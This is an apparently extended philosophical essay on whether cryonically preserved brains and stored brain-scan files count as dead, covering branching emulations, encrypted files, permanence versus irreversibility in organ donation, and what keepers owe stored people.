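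The view that the three stored files hold one person faces a problem if somebody runs all three. Three women wake up in different rooms, hear different news and begin to disagree. They cannot all be the same person as Ruth, because they are not the same person as one another, and none has a better claim to be Ruth than the others. Olson calls this the branching problem. Philosophers often reply that an emulation is Ruth only if there is no second one. But then a technician could end Ruth's life by switching on another machine elsewhere, which is hard to accept. On the railway theory, there were three people all along, who shared a single history until the files ran. This avoids the contradiction, but it makes the number of people in storage today depend on how many machines somebody starts in a hundred years.

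Brains can branch too, at least in thought experiments. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* describes one by Derek Parfit, in which surgeons divide his brain and put half into each of his two brothers. Both men wake up believing they are Parfit. But this requires surgery, and until someone performs it, a preserved brain gives only one candidate for being Ruth.

A related problem arises even with a single file. Olson imagines two Wittgenstein Societies, each with a copy of a scan made shortly before the philosopher's death. The British society wants only a replica to question, because it feels Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing. Similarly, nothing about Ruth's file makes it Ruth in suspension rather than a design for a new woman very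 like her. Someone warming a vitrified brain would not have to choose between reviving the original person and making a replica.

Erasing two of the three files would not kill Ruth, because the third still holds all the information about her, but it may wrong her. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI who pays for a backup every year. He says that a villain who deletes her backup wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs it and nobody notices. Ruth is worse off than Shriya, because Ruth has nothing except the files. If each file has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing within a century, erasing two of them raises the chance of losing her from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. Erasing the last file would kill Ruth if she still existed in it. If she had already ceased to exist, it would destroy the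 only means of bringing her back, which would hardly be a smaller loss.

Backups of different ages are harder to judge. Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and wakes up with no memory of the previous five months, which is perhaps more like amnesia than death. Schwitzgebel thinks it would have been much more like death if her last backup dated from when she was five. Restoring an old file could easily cause this kind of loss. If scanning ever became harmless, Ruth could be scanned at fifty and carry on with her life. If the file counts as Ruth in suspension, she would then be alive and suspended at the same time. In the Live Science article, the researcher Anders Sandberg asks whether inactive backups should own a share of the original's property. The question does not arise for a preserved brain, because no living person has a copy of it.

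### An encrypted file and a lost key

Suppose the company encrypts its only file of Ruth and then destroys the key. Whether she is dead by Merkle's test depends on the cipher. Many common ciphers use a 256-bit key, however long the file is. Someone who has the encrypted file therefore lacks at most 256 bits of information, and the right key would be easy to recognise because almost every wrong one would produce gibberish. The conditional entropy of the original file given the encrypted one is close to zero, so by this measure almost no information about Ruth has been lost.

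But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. A quantum computer could find the key in roughly 10³⁸ steps, which would still take trillions of years at the same speed. Merkle's test sets no time limit, so Ruth would not count as dead under it, however long it would take to read her file.

A one-time pad gives the opposite result. If 1 stands for a strong synapse and 0 for a weak one, Ruth's file for the ten-synapse brain might read 1011001110. Ten coin tosses produce a key, such as 0110100101, and changing each digit of the file where the key has a 1 gives the encrypted file 1101101011. Anyone with the key can undo the changes, but without it all 1,024 possible people fit the encrypted file equally well. Destroying the key therefore kills Ruth by Merkle's test, even though the disk that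 stores her file is untouched.

It is also hard to say where she was before that. If the encrypted file is in Oslo and the key is in Lima, neither alone contains any information about Ruth, but together they contain all of it. A brain cut in two is different, because each half would still contain some information about her.

Burning the key would leave the same uncertainty as cremating a body. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The ultimate physical limits of privacy* that he cannot rule out, in principle, that a civilisation in the very far future could reconstruct the writing on a burnt sheet of paper.

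Some ciphers let a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a thought experiment in which a conscious program runs inside such a cipher. If that is possible, somebody might run Ruth after the decryption key is gone. She would wake up and so would not be dead, but she would be cut off from everyone because nobody could read the machine's output.

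### Embryos, brains and files

Hughes compares a frozen brain to an embryo, because each contains information for a future self-aware person, though a brain may also contain the pattern of a person who has already lived. Neither is conscious, but people in deep sleep aren't either, so Hughes needs another way to decide which potential persons to treat as actual ones. He proposes the likelihood that they will become actual persons, which depends on whether this is possible and whether the people with recognised authority intend it. For example, doctors treat a foetus as a patient if its mother means to carry it to term. He also compares people in cryonic storage to soldiers missing in war, whom a court may declare dead after some years although they might still come home.

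This account describes well how courts and doctors behave, and Hughes does not think there is any deeper fact about who is alive. But likelihood is a poor guide to who is in suspension. A healthy frozen embryo may have an excellent chance of becoming a person, but it cannot bring anyone back, because it has never been a person. Ruth's brain might have a far smaller chance, but it could continue her life.

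Like a preserved brain, a file records somebody who has lived. But a thawed embryo develops by itself in a womb, and a well-vitrified brain might start again on warming. A file cannot do anything comparable under any conditions. Somebody would have to use it as instructions to build the entire thinking system. Still, if emulation became cheap, a file might be far more likely than a brain to lead to a living person, and Hughes's test would then rank the file higher.

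### What follows for files but not for brains

Someone who calls a vitrified brain suspended can point to a single object that once thought and might think again. She does not need to believe that a computer could ever be Ruth. Buben and Stokes object on the Blog of the APA that the information-theoretic definition makes being alive depend on future technology rather than on the body's present state. She can reply, in agreement with Gilmore, that the brain's own condition is what counts. Someone who calls a file suspended cannot give this reply, because whether a disk contains Ruth can depend on a decryption key in another city.

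Anyone who says that Ruth is suspended in the file has to accept that a running emulation would be Ruth and that Ruth is information. It follows that Ruth could be in three places at once, could be in suspension while she was out shopping, and could die because somebody burnt a sheet of paper. None of this is contradictory, and a convinced patternist may not mind it. Anyone who objects can still protect the file as the only means of bringing Ruth back, without claiming that she is in it.

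A brain preserved by ASC falls between the two. If emulation is the only way to revive Ruth, anyone who calls her suspended must accept that an emulation would be her. But until slicing begins, there is only one of her, and losing an encryption key cannot make her unrecoverable.

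## A revival that is possible but never happens

Nobody ever revives Ruth, but so far this has hardly affected the verdict on her. Merkle's criterion depends only on whether someone could recover her, and most accounts of suspended animation depend only on whether her body could live again. Many people will think that her never waking up is the most important fact about her, and that these views leave it out.

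The disagreement involves the words "irreversible" and "permanent", which people often use interchangeably. A stop is irreversible if nothing can undo it, and permanent if nothing ever does. Every irreversible stop is therefore permanent, but a permanent stop can be reversible. If a clock runs down and nobody ever winds it again, it has stopped permanently but not irreversibly, because winding it would have restarted it.

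More uses the distinction to describe two kinds of death. A person is theoretically dead when nobody could restore her consciousness even in principle, and permanently dead when nobody ever will, whether or not anyone could. He says that someone who exists only as stored information is permanently but not theoretically dead if nobody will ever pay to revive her. Ruth also fits this description, but people who ask whether she is dead could mean either kind of death.

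### Organ donors whose hearts might restart

Doctors already deal with a short version of Ruth's case in donation after circulatory death. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death* (Joffe, Carcillo and colleagues, 2011) describes the usual procedure. A patient on life support, or the family, decides to end it and agrees to donation. Doctors then withdraw the support. If circulation stops within an hour or two, they wait another two to ten minutes, depending on the hospital and the country, and declare death. Surgeons then begin to remove the organs. They may not start earlier because of the dead donor rule, which requires a donor to be dead before anyone takes her vital organs.

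When the doctors declare death, resuscitation might still work. A team could compress the patient's chest or connect her to a machine that oxygenates her blood outside the body, but nobody will, because the patient or the family has refused resuscitation. Her circulation has therefore stopped permanently but perhaps not irreversibly, and the Uniform Determination of Death Act requires it to have stopped irreversibly.

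The wait is there in case the heart restarts by itself. Joffe and colleagues complained that the evidence for a safe interval was very thin. In the five studies behind it, published between 1912 and 1970, the researchers had clearly monitored only five patients for more than two minutes after the heart's activity stopped. In *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (2026), Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues cite better evidence from a later, large study with continuous monitoring, in which the longest interval before any heart restarted unaided was 4 minutes and 20 seconds. They recommend waiting at least five minutes, which leaves a margin of forty seconds.

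The neurologist James Bernat gives the standard defence of the practice in *How the distinction between "irreversible" and "permanent" illuminates circulatory-respiratory death determination* (2010). If circulation will not return by itself and doctors will not restore it, its loss soon becomes irreversible. Bernat calls permanence "a perfect surrogate indicator for irreversibility", and using it lets doctors declare death earlier. They do much the same outside transplantation. When a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order dies on an ordinary ward, nobody tries to restart her heart to check that it can't be restarted. McGee and Gardiner, in *Donation after the circulatory determination of death*, add that it is hard to know when the loss of circulation becomes irreversible, and that insisting on irreversibility might have unwelcome consequences for how doctors declare death generally.

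Procaccio and colleagues surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries for the European Society for Organ Transplantation. At least three-quarters agreed that death "should be defined as the permanent absence of brain function", where "permanent" means that the function will not resume by itself and nobody will restore it. They did not agree on a definition for every country to adopt. Most of the experts had worked in donation or transplantation for ten years or more, and Bernat helped to write the report. The survey is good evidence of what donation specialists think, but it does not show that they are right.

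Bernat's argument works for the donor because a brain without blood decays, so a stop that is permanent but not yet irreversible after five minutes will soon become irreversible. The argument does not extend to Ruth, because preservation prevents this decay. Her stop can remain permanent without becoming irreversible for as long as her storage lasts. In her case, permanence is not a sign that irreversibility will soon follow, so if permanence makes her dead, it has to be enough on its own.

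### Why permanence may not be enough

Joffe and colleagues report an example by the philosopher Don Marquis. Joe has a heart attack, and Fred, a doctor standing next to him, refuses to resuscitate him because Joe is his rival, although resuscitation would have worked. Joe's circulation never returns, so it stopped permanently when he collapsed. Fred obviously let a living man die. But if a permanent stop were death, Joe would already have been dead when Fred refused to help, and since nobody has a duty to resuscitate a corpse, Fred would have done nothing wrong.

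Defenders of permanence answer that doctors are right not to resuscitate a donor, whereas Fred was wrong not to help Joe. Marquis replies that ethics cannot settle a question about physical capacities. A friend's china is fragile even though it would be wrong to smash it. The physician Robert Truog describes three patients in identical physical states. The first is a donor whom nobody will resuscitate, the second is a patient whom a team has started to resuscitate, and the third is a donor whose parents change their minds after five minutes and demand resuscitation. On the permanence standard, only the first is dead, although no examination could distinguish her from the others.

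Joffe and colleagues conclude that doctors who declare death on the basis of permanence mistake a prognosis (the patient will not be revived) for a diagnosis (the patient is dead). A drowning man whom nobody will save is going to die, but he is still alive.

This account of death is convincing, but it does not show that donation is wrong. Someone might accept that the donor is still dying and argue that taking her organs then does her no harm. Joffe and colleagues acknowledge that donation could be defended this way, but they reject the practice and want a moratorium until the public knows what it involves.

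Normothermic regional perfusion, a newer technique, makes permanence harder to defend. After the donor is declared dead, surgeons restart circulation in part of the body to preserve the organs, but keep blood from reaching the brain. Procaccio and colleagues accept this if too little blood reaches the brain to restore its function. But the brain then stays inactive partly because the surgeons are keeping blood from it. They therefore help to create the permanence that satisfies the dead donor rule, which is supposed to limit what they may do.

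### Passing away and de-animation

The neurologist Alan Shewmon proposed in 2010 that "death" covers two events. A person passes away when the organism as a whole stops functioning permanently, which ends her life as a member of society, as birth began it. She de-animates when the stop becomes irreversible and the living organism no longer exists, as it began to exist at conception. On this proposal, surgeons could take organs from someone who had passed away but not yet de-animated. (This is not what More means by "deanimate", a word he uses for people who are not dead.)

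Philosophers debated the proposal in University at Buffalo's *Shewmon* (2021). Stephen Kershnar asked what anyone gains by treating passing away as death, when it could instead be the point at which surgeons may take organs and relatives may begin to grieve. Neil Feit thought that "death" expresses a biological concept and that passing away is something else. A participant signing as David H replied that people at a bedside have nearly always taken the loss of breath and pulse as the moment of death, and can hardly be expected to wait for a later point that nobody can see.

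In a donor, the two events are only a short time apart. If a team had vitrified Ruth's whole body so well that it could start again, the events might be centuries apart. Under Shewmon's terms, her children could then mourn her and inherit her house while her doctors continued to look after someone they might save. This is sensible, but whether Ruth has passed away still depends on the future, because passing away has to be permanent. If somebody woke her in year 200, it would turn out that she had never passed away, even though her children had held a funeral.

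### Four senses of "possible"

Irreversibility has its own problems, because "cannot" has several meanings. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, doctors who say they "cannot" restart a patient's circulation may mean that they have no suitable machine, that the patient has refused it, or that they know it would make no difference. Four senses matter for people in storage. Suppose Ruth's brain is preserved well enough that the laws of nature permit her revival, but nobody ever attempts it.

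1. **By present medicine**, nobody can revive her, so she is dead.
2. **By future technology**, meaning methods that people will in fact develop, she is not dead if they eventually learn how to revive her, even if they never use the method on her. If they never learn, she is dead.
3. **By the laws of nature**, she is not dead, whether or not anyone ever builds the necessary machines. This is the sense in Merkle's criterion.
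4. **Given what those in control are willing to do**, she is dead for as long as the people who keep her brain refuse to revive her or to let anyone else try.

The fourth sense is close to permanence but not the same. Ruth's keepers might be willing to revive her but go bankrupt before they can, in which case her stop is permanent although nobody refused. Or they might refuse for a century and then appoint a new director who agrees. Under the fourth sense, she would cease to be dead when the director was appointed, before anyone had opened her container.

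### Hershenov's objections

Hershenov (2003), in *The Problematic Role of “Irreversibility” in the Definition of Death*, argues that a definition of death should not mention irreversibility. Like Gilmore, he thinks a person's status should not depend on the medicine available in a particular hospital or century. He imagines frozen people on their way to a clinic that can revive them. During the journey, the last technician who knows the procedure dies. If death required irreversibility, the travellers would go from alive to dead although nothing had happened to them.

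Appealing to future medicine or the laws of nature leads to other results that he finds hard to accept. If nearly everyone chose to be frozen, billions of people would be alive for centuries in their containers, and coroners could declare people dead only if something like an explosion or a collision had destroyed their bodies. And if revival turned out to violate a law of biology, the people in the containers would have been dead all along without anyone knowing.

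The first group of objections rules out the first sense of "possible". It applies equally to the second and fourth senses, which also let Ruth's status change when nothing in her brain has changed. It does not affect the third sense, because the laws of nature are the same in every hospital and every century.

The objections to the third sense are weaker. Someone who accepts Merkle's criterion can say that the billions are not dead without calling them alive. Hershenov replies in a note that millions of people would still not have died hundreds of years after their births. This is true, but if we can accept that one well-preserved person has not died, we should be able to accept the same of a billion. It is also not absurd that they might have been dead all along, since a frozen embryo can be dead for years without the clinic knowing.

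At least one philosopher, Peter van Inwagen, accepts that the frozen are alive. Eberl (2008), in *Potentiality, Possibility, and the Irreversibility of Death*, quotes him on a frozen cat, which he calls "a living corpse" because he thinks its life continues in the movements of its electrons and other particles. Eberl answers that the particles in a skeleton keep moving too. Van Inwagen can say that only the cat is ready to resume its normal life when it warms up. But then the cat counts as alive because it is ready, rather than because its particles move, and someone still has to explain what counts as being ready.

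Hershenov's own test, which follows the philosopher Lawrence Becker, is that people are dead once their organs cannot restart without outside help. By this test, a sailor whose heart stops underwater and restarts unaided on the beach has not died, but a drowned woman whom paramedics revive has died and come back to life. Hershenov accepts that this happens to thousands of people every day. Buben and Stokes describe the case of Benjamin Schreiber, a prisoner serving a life sentence in Iowa who needed resuscitation in 2015. He later told a court that he had died and so had completed his sentence, but the court ruled that he was plainly not dead. Hershenov could agree that Schreiber was alive by then, but would probably have to say that he had been dead for a while in 2015.

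By this test Ruth has been dead since her heart stopped, whatever happens later. This changes less in practice than one might expect, because Hershenov thinks that death may be reversible and that being dead is therefore not enough to make someone's organs available. In his view, surgeons would wrong a dead person if taking her organs prevented a foreseeable revival, and they should generally leave alone someone willing to pay for her own preservation. He therefore gives the dead some of the protection that other philosophers reserve for people who have not died.

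Eberl agrees that a frozen person is dead and that revival would bring her back to life, but he doesn't want to say the same of everyone paramedics resuscitate. Following Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, he thinks the soul is what organises a living body, and he distinguishes an active potential to live from a passive one. An embryo has an active potential because it can develop by itself in a suitable environment, while a frozen body has only a passive potential because others must thaw and repair it. He thinks resuscitation only restarts functions that the body can then carry on by itself.

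The distinction between starting a body and rebuilding one is useful, but Eberl does not keep to it. He also has to explain why a patient on a heart-lung machine during surgery is alive. He says that some of her own functions continue, but also that she keeps the capacity for heartbeat and breathing because available technology can restore them. This makes her status depend partly on the hospital's equipment, which is what Hershenov objected to.

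### The charge of circularity

Cryonics Archive's *He's Dead, Jim* objects to a common argument that cryonics cannot work because the people in storage are dead. If "dead" means that nobody can ever revive them, the argument is circular. If it means only that they meet today's medical standards for death, the premise is true but does not show that revival is impossible.

The article quotes the mathematician Thomas Donaldson, who asked California courts for permission to have his brain preserved before his natural death. He observed that people bury the dead, let them decay to dry bones, and then point to the bones as evidence that death is irreversible.

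The charge is fair, but a critic of cryonics can easily avoid it. Buben and Stokes, for example, list what doctors would have to do to revive a preserved person, which might include reversing ageing, curing the original disease and growing a new body. They don't need to call the person "dead" to doubt that anyone will ever manage this.

Cryonicists can make a similar mistake in the other direction. According to the Independent Cryonics Educators Program's *The various meanings of "death"*, anyone doctors revive from storage was never dead in the common dictionary sense, because her vital functions did not stop permanently. This is true by definition, but it applies only to people who are revived. By the same definition, Ruth has been dead since her heart stopped.

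### Twins in storage

Suppose the hearts of twin sisters, Ada and Bea, stop on the same day. A team preserves their brains in exactly the same way and stores them side by side. To keep the comparison simple, suppose neither brain needs repair, and each would work again if warmed and given a new body. In year 200 doctors revive Ada. They never get round to reviving Bea, and in year 300 a fire destroys her brain.

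| View | Ada in year 100 | Bea in year 100 | When Bea dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-theoretic criterion | Not dead | Not dead | Year 300 |
| Permanence | Not dead | Dead | The day her heart stops |
| Neither alive nor dead in suspension | Neither | Neither | Year 300 |
| Hershenov's test | Dead | Dead | The day her heart stops |

On the first three views, Ada dies only once, at the end of her second period of life, while on Hershenov's she dies twice. If the brains had needed extensive repair, Gilmore would count both sisters as dead in year 100 and say that the doctors later restored Ada to life.

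Only the permanence view treats the sisters differently in year 100, when nobody could find any difference between their brains. Suppose a technician switches the labels on their containers by mistake in year 150, and the doctors later choose the container labelled "Ada". They revive Bea, and the fire destroys Ada. The permanence view then has the strange consequence that the technician's mistake in year 150 determined which sister was already dead in year 100.

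A defender of permanence could say that a stop becomes permanent only when somebody decides not to reverse it, as with a do-not-resuscitate order. On this view, neither sister is dead in year 100, because nobody has decided anything. But if the storage company's board votes in year 250 never to revive Bea, she dies when the vote passes, even though nobody has touched her container. If a later board overturns the vote, she is no longer dead. The vote matters a good deal to Bea's future, but it is hard to believe that it kills her.

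### Whether the future can settle it

Some facts about the present depend on what happens later. A sentence is someone's last words only if she never speaks again. Hershenov grants that later events may determine whether a battle was the start of a world war, but he says they cannot determine whether the battle took place. He thinks the permanence view requires backward causation, because a future revival would have to cause someone's survival now.

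This accusation goes too far, because the permanence view doesn't require backward causation. Bea's heart and brain have stopped in year 100, whatever happens afterwards. A defender of permanence can use "dead" to mean that the stop is final, just as we call words someone's "last" when no others follow.

The problem is that people also use the fact of death to decide what they may do. Suppose the fire was arson and a prosecutor charges the arsonist with killing Bea. On the permanence view, the arsonist can reply that she had already been dead for three hundred years. But this would be true only because he burnt her brain, since otherwise doctors might have revived her in year 400. Fred could use the same defence for letting Joe die. A definition of death is bad if it gives someone a defence because he committed the crime.

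More makes a related point about a doctor called Robinson, who could restart a man's heart. An onlooker may regard the outcome as already settled, but Robinson cannot, because it depends on what she decides. Ruth's keepers are in the same position. They cannot refuse to revive her on the grounds that her death is permanent, because it is permanent only if they don't revive her.

Buben and Stokes suggest that if the future is not yet settled, people in storage are neither alive nor dead while the outcome is undetermined. Gilmore also describes a dried tardigrade as neither alive nor dead, but because of the condition of its body. Waiting for the outcome does not help the permanence view much. After the fire, Bea's stop turns out to have been permanent from the beginning, so her death certificate would have to give a date on which it was not yet true that she was dead.

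Whether Bea's stop was permanent can therefore reasonably depend on what happens later. But if the word "dead" is to guide the people looking after her in year 100, it has to describe something about her at that time.

### A crew that never wakes

People are used to thinking of anyone in a cryonics facility as dead, which may distort their judgement about Bea. An example set on a spaceship avoids this problem. Suppose twelve healthy astronauts enter suspended animation for a voyage of two hundred years. Their metabolism stops completely, and a clock is set to start the machines that will warm them on arrival. In year 50 the clock breaks. The ship drifts off course with the crew intact, nobody finds it, and in year 300 it falls into a star.

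It seems clear that the astronauts die in year 300. On the permanence view, they died when they entered suspended animation, because none of them ever lived again. But a crew in the same condition on a ship with a working clock would only have been suspended. Year 50, when the clock failed, is not a good answer either, because the fault did not change the crew's condition and another ship could have rescued them in year 60. They were very unlikely to survive from year 50 on, but that is not the same as being dead.

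Bea differs from the astronauts because she was ill, her heart had stopped and a doctor had declared her dead. Her brain might also have been damaged, if the case did not rule this out. Someone could argue that one of these facts made her dead before the fire. But the fact that nobody woke her is not enough to make her dead, because nobody woke the astronauts either.

The lost ship also shows that Merkle's criterion needs refining. Cremation loses information partly because some of the fire's light escapes for good. Suppose the ship also drifts too far away for any rescuer ever to reach. It would be strange if the astronauts died at that moment, when nothing had changed on board. The criterion should therefore depend on what someone already with the remains could recover. A person on the ship could recover the crew, but nobody could be with all the light and smoke from a cremation, because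 they spread out in every direction.

### A record that lasts for ever

Bea's brain is eventually destroyed, so she has a date of death on every view. Suppose instead that Ruth's brain stays intact for ever but nobody revives her. On the permanence view, she died on the day her heart stopped, as Bea did. On the information-theoretic view, she never dies. If warming alone would revive her, those who think suspended people are neither alive nor dead must say she stays in that state for ever.

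The example shows how much the views can differ. If the fire that destroys Bea happens in year 3,000 instead of year 300, then by Merkle's criterion she dies 2,700 years later, although she thinks and feels nothing in the extra time. If there were no fire and her container lasted for ever, she would never die by this criterion, but no real container will last that long.

A revival can be possible even if it never happens. Ruth's keepers could revive her on any day of her storage, even if the storage never ends and they never revive her. The ancient Greek philosopher Diodorus Cronus would have disagreed, because he held that only what is or will be true is possible. On his view, a revival that never happens is impossible, so there is no difference between a permanent stop and an irreversible one. But Aristotle had already given a good reason to distinguish them. A cloak may wear out without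 anyone cutting it up, even though someone could have done so.

It still sounds wrong to say that a woman who will never have another thought has not died. This is partly because people hear "not dead" as "alive", which nobody needs to claim, and partly because Ruth's life is in fact over. The day her heart stopped was the last day of her life because nobody ever revived her, just as a sentence is someone's last words because she never speaks again.

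Merkle's criterion marks the point after which nobody could save a person, and Ruth never reaches it. If he is right about death, she never dies, even though her life has a last day. This leaves open whether never dying in this sense is any better for her than dying would have been.

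## What a person loses by being stored forever

Whether Ruth is dead and how much she has lost are separate questions. A patient in a permanent coma is alive, but she has lost nearly everything that makes life worth having. So proving that Ruth is not dead would not show that she is any better off than the dead.

### Epicurus and the deprivation account

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC) denied that being dead is bad for anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument, which in outline runs as follows:

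1. Only experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
2. Anything else is bad for her only if it causes her to have bad experiences.
3. Being dead is not an experience and does not cause any.
4. So being dead is not bad for her.

Epicurus also thought that a dead person no longer exists. Ruth may still exist in storage, but this hardly matters, because the argument depends only on her having no experiences. A consistent Epicurean should say that endless storage is not bad for her either, nor for a healthy woman whom somebody drugs in her sleep and stores forever.

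The second premise is the weak one. In 1970 the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that something can be bad for a person because of the good things it prevents. Suppose a drug makes a man sleep through his daughter's wedding. He feels no pain, but the drug was bad for him because he missed a celebration he would have enjoyed. An Epicurean can deny this, but few people would be indifferent to taking such a drug. Someone stored forever likewise feels no pain but misses everything they would have enjoyed if they had been run.

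Nagel's point leads to the deprivation account, on which death is bad for us because of the good life it takes away. We judge how bad an event was for someone by comparing her whole life with the life she would have had without it. The encyclopedia gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she had lived, she would have had 25 good years and then five years of suffering. The good years outweigh the bad, so her death is bad for her. If those 25 years would have been wretched instead, her death might be good for her.

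If Hilda goes into storage at 25 and never wakes, she misses the same thirty years she would have missed by dying then. The time in storage adds nothing good or bad to her life. Endless storage is therefore exactly as bad for her as death would have been, and we can conclude this without deciding whether she is dead, suspended or something else.

Ruth's status might affect when the loss occurs. Epicureans ask when death makes someone worse off, since afterwards nobody seems to be left to be worse off. If Ruth still exists in year 100, at least somebody is missing something. But the encyclopedia article argues that a corpse cannot fare well or badly, and the same may be true of a brain in which nothing is happening. Feldman's view avoids the problem. If a death is bad because one whole life is worse than another, that comparison is true regardless of time, so the harm doesn't have to occur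 at a particular moment.

Whether a gap ends matters much more than how long it lasts. The encyclopedia article grants that if machines could take people apart and later rebuild them, nobody would be very upset about the gaps. Ada, the twin whom doctors revived in year 200, lost her friends and her century, but she got the rest of her life, which Bea never did. The permanence of Bea's stop determines how much she lost, even though it was a poor test of whether she was already dead in year 100.

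### What a chance is worth

Nobody yet knows whether Ruth will wake, but storage preserves any chance she has, while cremation would destroy it. Suppose she has a 10 per cent chance of being revived and would then have 50 good years. Her expected future is 0.10 × 50 = 5 good years, all of which would be lost if somebody erased her record. If she already had no chance of revival, her expected future would be zero whether her record was stored or erased.

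Ruth will get either 50 years or none, so the figure of five years is only an average. It makes more sense for a group. If ten people each have a 10 per cent chance of being woken, on average one of them will wake and live for 50 years. Someone who erases all ten records takes away 50 years of life on average, although nobody will ever know who would have lived them.

Ruth's 10 per cent chance of revival might be the product of a 50 per cent chance that enough of her brain survives, a 40 per cent chance that somebody then learns how to revive her, and a 50 per cent chance that her keepers would be willing to do it. If the keepers bind themselves to revive her when they can, her chance doubles to 20 per cent and she has ten expected years. If they resolve never to revive her and nobody can overrule them, she has none, even though her brain is untouched. She then loses as much as she would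 if a fire destroyed her brain, except that the keepers could still change their minds.

Nagel suggested that missing out on something is a misfortune only if it was possible enough. Most people, for example, don't think it a misfortune that they aren't geniuses. Multiplying the years a person could gain by the probability of gaining them gives a similar result without a cut-off, since a one-in-a-billion chance of 50 more years is worth about a second and a half of life.

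### When revival would be worse than erasure

Cryonicists often argue that they have nothing to lose. *The case for cryonics* (Moen, 2015) defends a careful version of this argument, in which cryonics can be a rational choice even if it has only a small chance of working, because burial and cremation make death certain. Ettinger made the bolder claim that with bad luck the frozen "will simply remain dead", as they would have in the grave.

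Story (2024), in *Cryonics*, argues that people who are revived might be worse off than dead. They could end up in what he calls a Trap Situation, in which someone's life has permanently stopped being worth living and she cannot end it. Unscrupulous researchers might revive someone to experiment on her. Or a company might run her in a virtual world at 10,000 times normal speed and forbid her to leave because residents are profitable. She would then endure 500,000 years of tedium in fifty years of ordinary time.

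Such cases can change the sum. Suppose that besides her 10 per cent chance of 50 good years, Ruth has a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 miserable years, each as bad as a good year is good. Her expected future is then 5 − 10 = −5 years, so erasure would be better for her. But an optimist could just as easily add a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 good years, which would make storage better. When the stakes are this large, the result depends almost entirely on small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Story's argument shows that storage carries some risk, but he does not claim that it is a bad bet.

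He also doubts that Ruth can judge in advance whether a distant future would be good for her, because living in it would change what she wants. Someone living in 400 BC could not have known whether life in the United States today would suit them. This makes the "50 good years" in the example less certain, but it gives us equal reason to doubt any confident prediction that she would be miserable.

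Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether to take the chance. An article from the Prindle Institute argues that it is unreasonable to prefer any future life, however bad, to certain annihilation. That is probably right if the future might include torture, but accepting a small risk of something terrible is not necessarily foolish, since people do so whenever they have children or go to war.

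Because people differ, keepers have good reason to ask them what they want before they go into storage. Hughes suggests that people leave instructions for what to do if an examination of the brain shows too little left to restore the original person. Some would want their keepers to go ahead anyway and bring a new person to life. Ruth might also write down which kinds of future she would refuse to wake up in.

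### Storing, declining to revive and erasing

A keeper might be a company, a government or an AI. It can harm someone by storing her, leaving her in storage or erasing her.

Suppose a keeper stores a healthy forty-year-old woman against her will, using a method that would let him wake her safely. If he wakes her a week later, he has done something like kidnapping her. If he never wakes her, she loses the forty or so years of life that a murderer would have taken from her. By Merkle's criterion he has not killed her as long as her brain stays intact, but her loss is the same. If the law against murder did not cover what he did, it would need changing.

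If a woman with an hour to live asks for cremation and the keeper stores her instead, he takes at most an hour of life from her and gives her a chance of revival that she did not want. He wrongs her by overriding her wishes about her body and future, and how serious that wrong is depends a good deal on what he intends to do with her.

Declining to revive someone is not killing her, and it is not quite letting her die either, because she does not get worse while her keepers hesitate, as a drowning man would. Suppose Ruth's brain has a 0.1 per cent chance of being destroyed in an accident each year. If her keepers wait a century for a safer method, the chance that she is still intact falls to about 90 per cent, and her five expected years fall to about four and a half. The safer method may well be worth that loss, but the keepers can use the same reasoning every year. Each year's delay shortens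 Ruth's expected life by only about two days, which seems negligible, but if they keep postponing forever, she is never revived and loses all five years.

If a stored person is not already dead, her keepers let her die when her storage is about to fail and they could save her but do nothing. The philosopher James Rachels argued that letting someone die can be as bad as killing him. In his example, retold in *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect*, one woman poisons her uncle's coffee. Another, who also wants her uncle dead, sees him drink poison by accident and withholds the antidote. The second woman seems no better than the first. But she has the antidote in her hand and a wicked motive, so the example shows little about a keeper who lacks the means to save everyone in his care.

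Whether the keepers must revive Ruth depends partly on the cost. If they only had to press a button, refusing would be very hard to excuse. If reviving her would use up the money for a thousand life-saving operations, they could reasonably spend it on the operations instead. Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg make a similar point about present medicine in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*. People may call intensive care for a ninety-year-old futile because it is expensive, but nobody would refuse her an aspirin that would save her.

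Some keepers owe the person they store more than a stranger would. A kidnapper must free his victim even if the locksmith is expensive, and whoever stored a healthy woman against her will must likewise wake her, even at great expense. A company that took a customer's money and promised to revive her also has a duty to her that a stranger does not.

It is less clear what people centuries from now would owe to strangers in storage. *The cryonic refugee* (2022) considers whether revived people would be like refugees from the past. It finds that the comparison fails under the 1951 Refugee Convention, partly because the Convention restricts the kind of persecution a refugee must be fleeing. The ordinary duty to rescue people in danger is a better candidate for the basis of any duty to help, since it does not require persecution and already takes into account the burden on the rescuer.

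Erasing Ruth's record kills her if she was not yet dead, and otherwise destroys the means of bringing her back. Either way, she loses five expected years. That is a serious loss, though less than a healthy woman of forty loses if she is murdered. Ruth loses nothing if nobody could ever have revived her, and erasing her may be a kindness if she left instructions to do so rather than let an abuser have her.

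A keeper who had already decided never to revive Ruth cannot excuse erasing her by saying that she had no chance of revival and so lost nothing. This defence is no better than the arsonist's in Bea's case, since Ruth had no chance only because the keeper had decided not to revive her, and he could have handed her to somebody else.

### Thomas Donaldson's suit

Donaldson sued in 1990 for the right to have a team preserve him before his tumour destroyed his brain. He also asked the courts to protect his helpers from prosecution and to stop the coroner from examining his body. The Los Angeles Times' *Tumor Victim Loses Bid to Freeze Head Before Death* (1990) describes how technicians would anaesthetise him, connect him to a heart-lung machine, replace his blood with protective chemicals as he cooled, and remove his head for storage.

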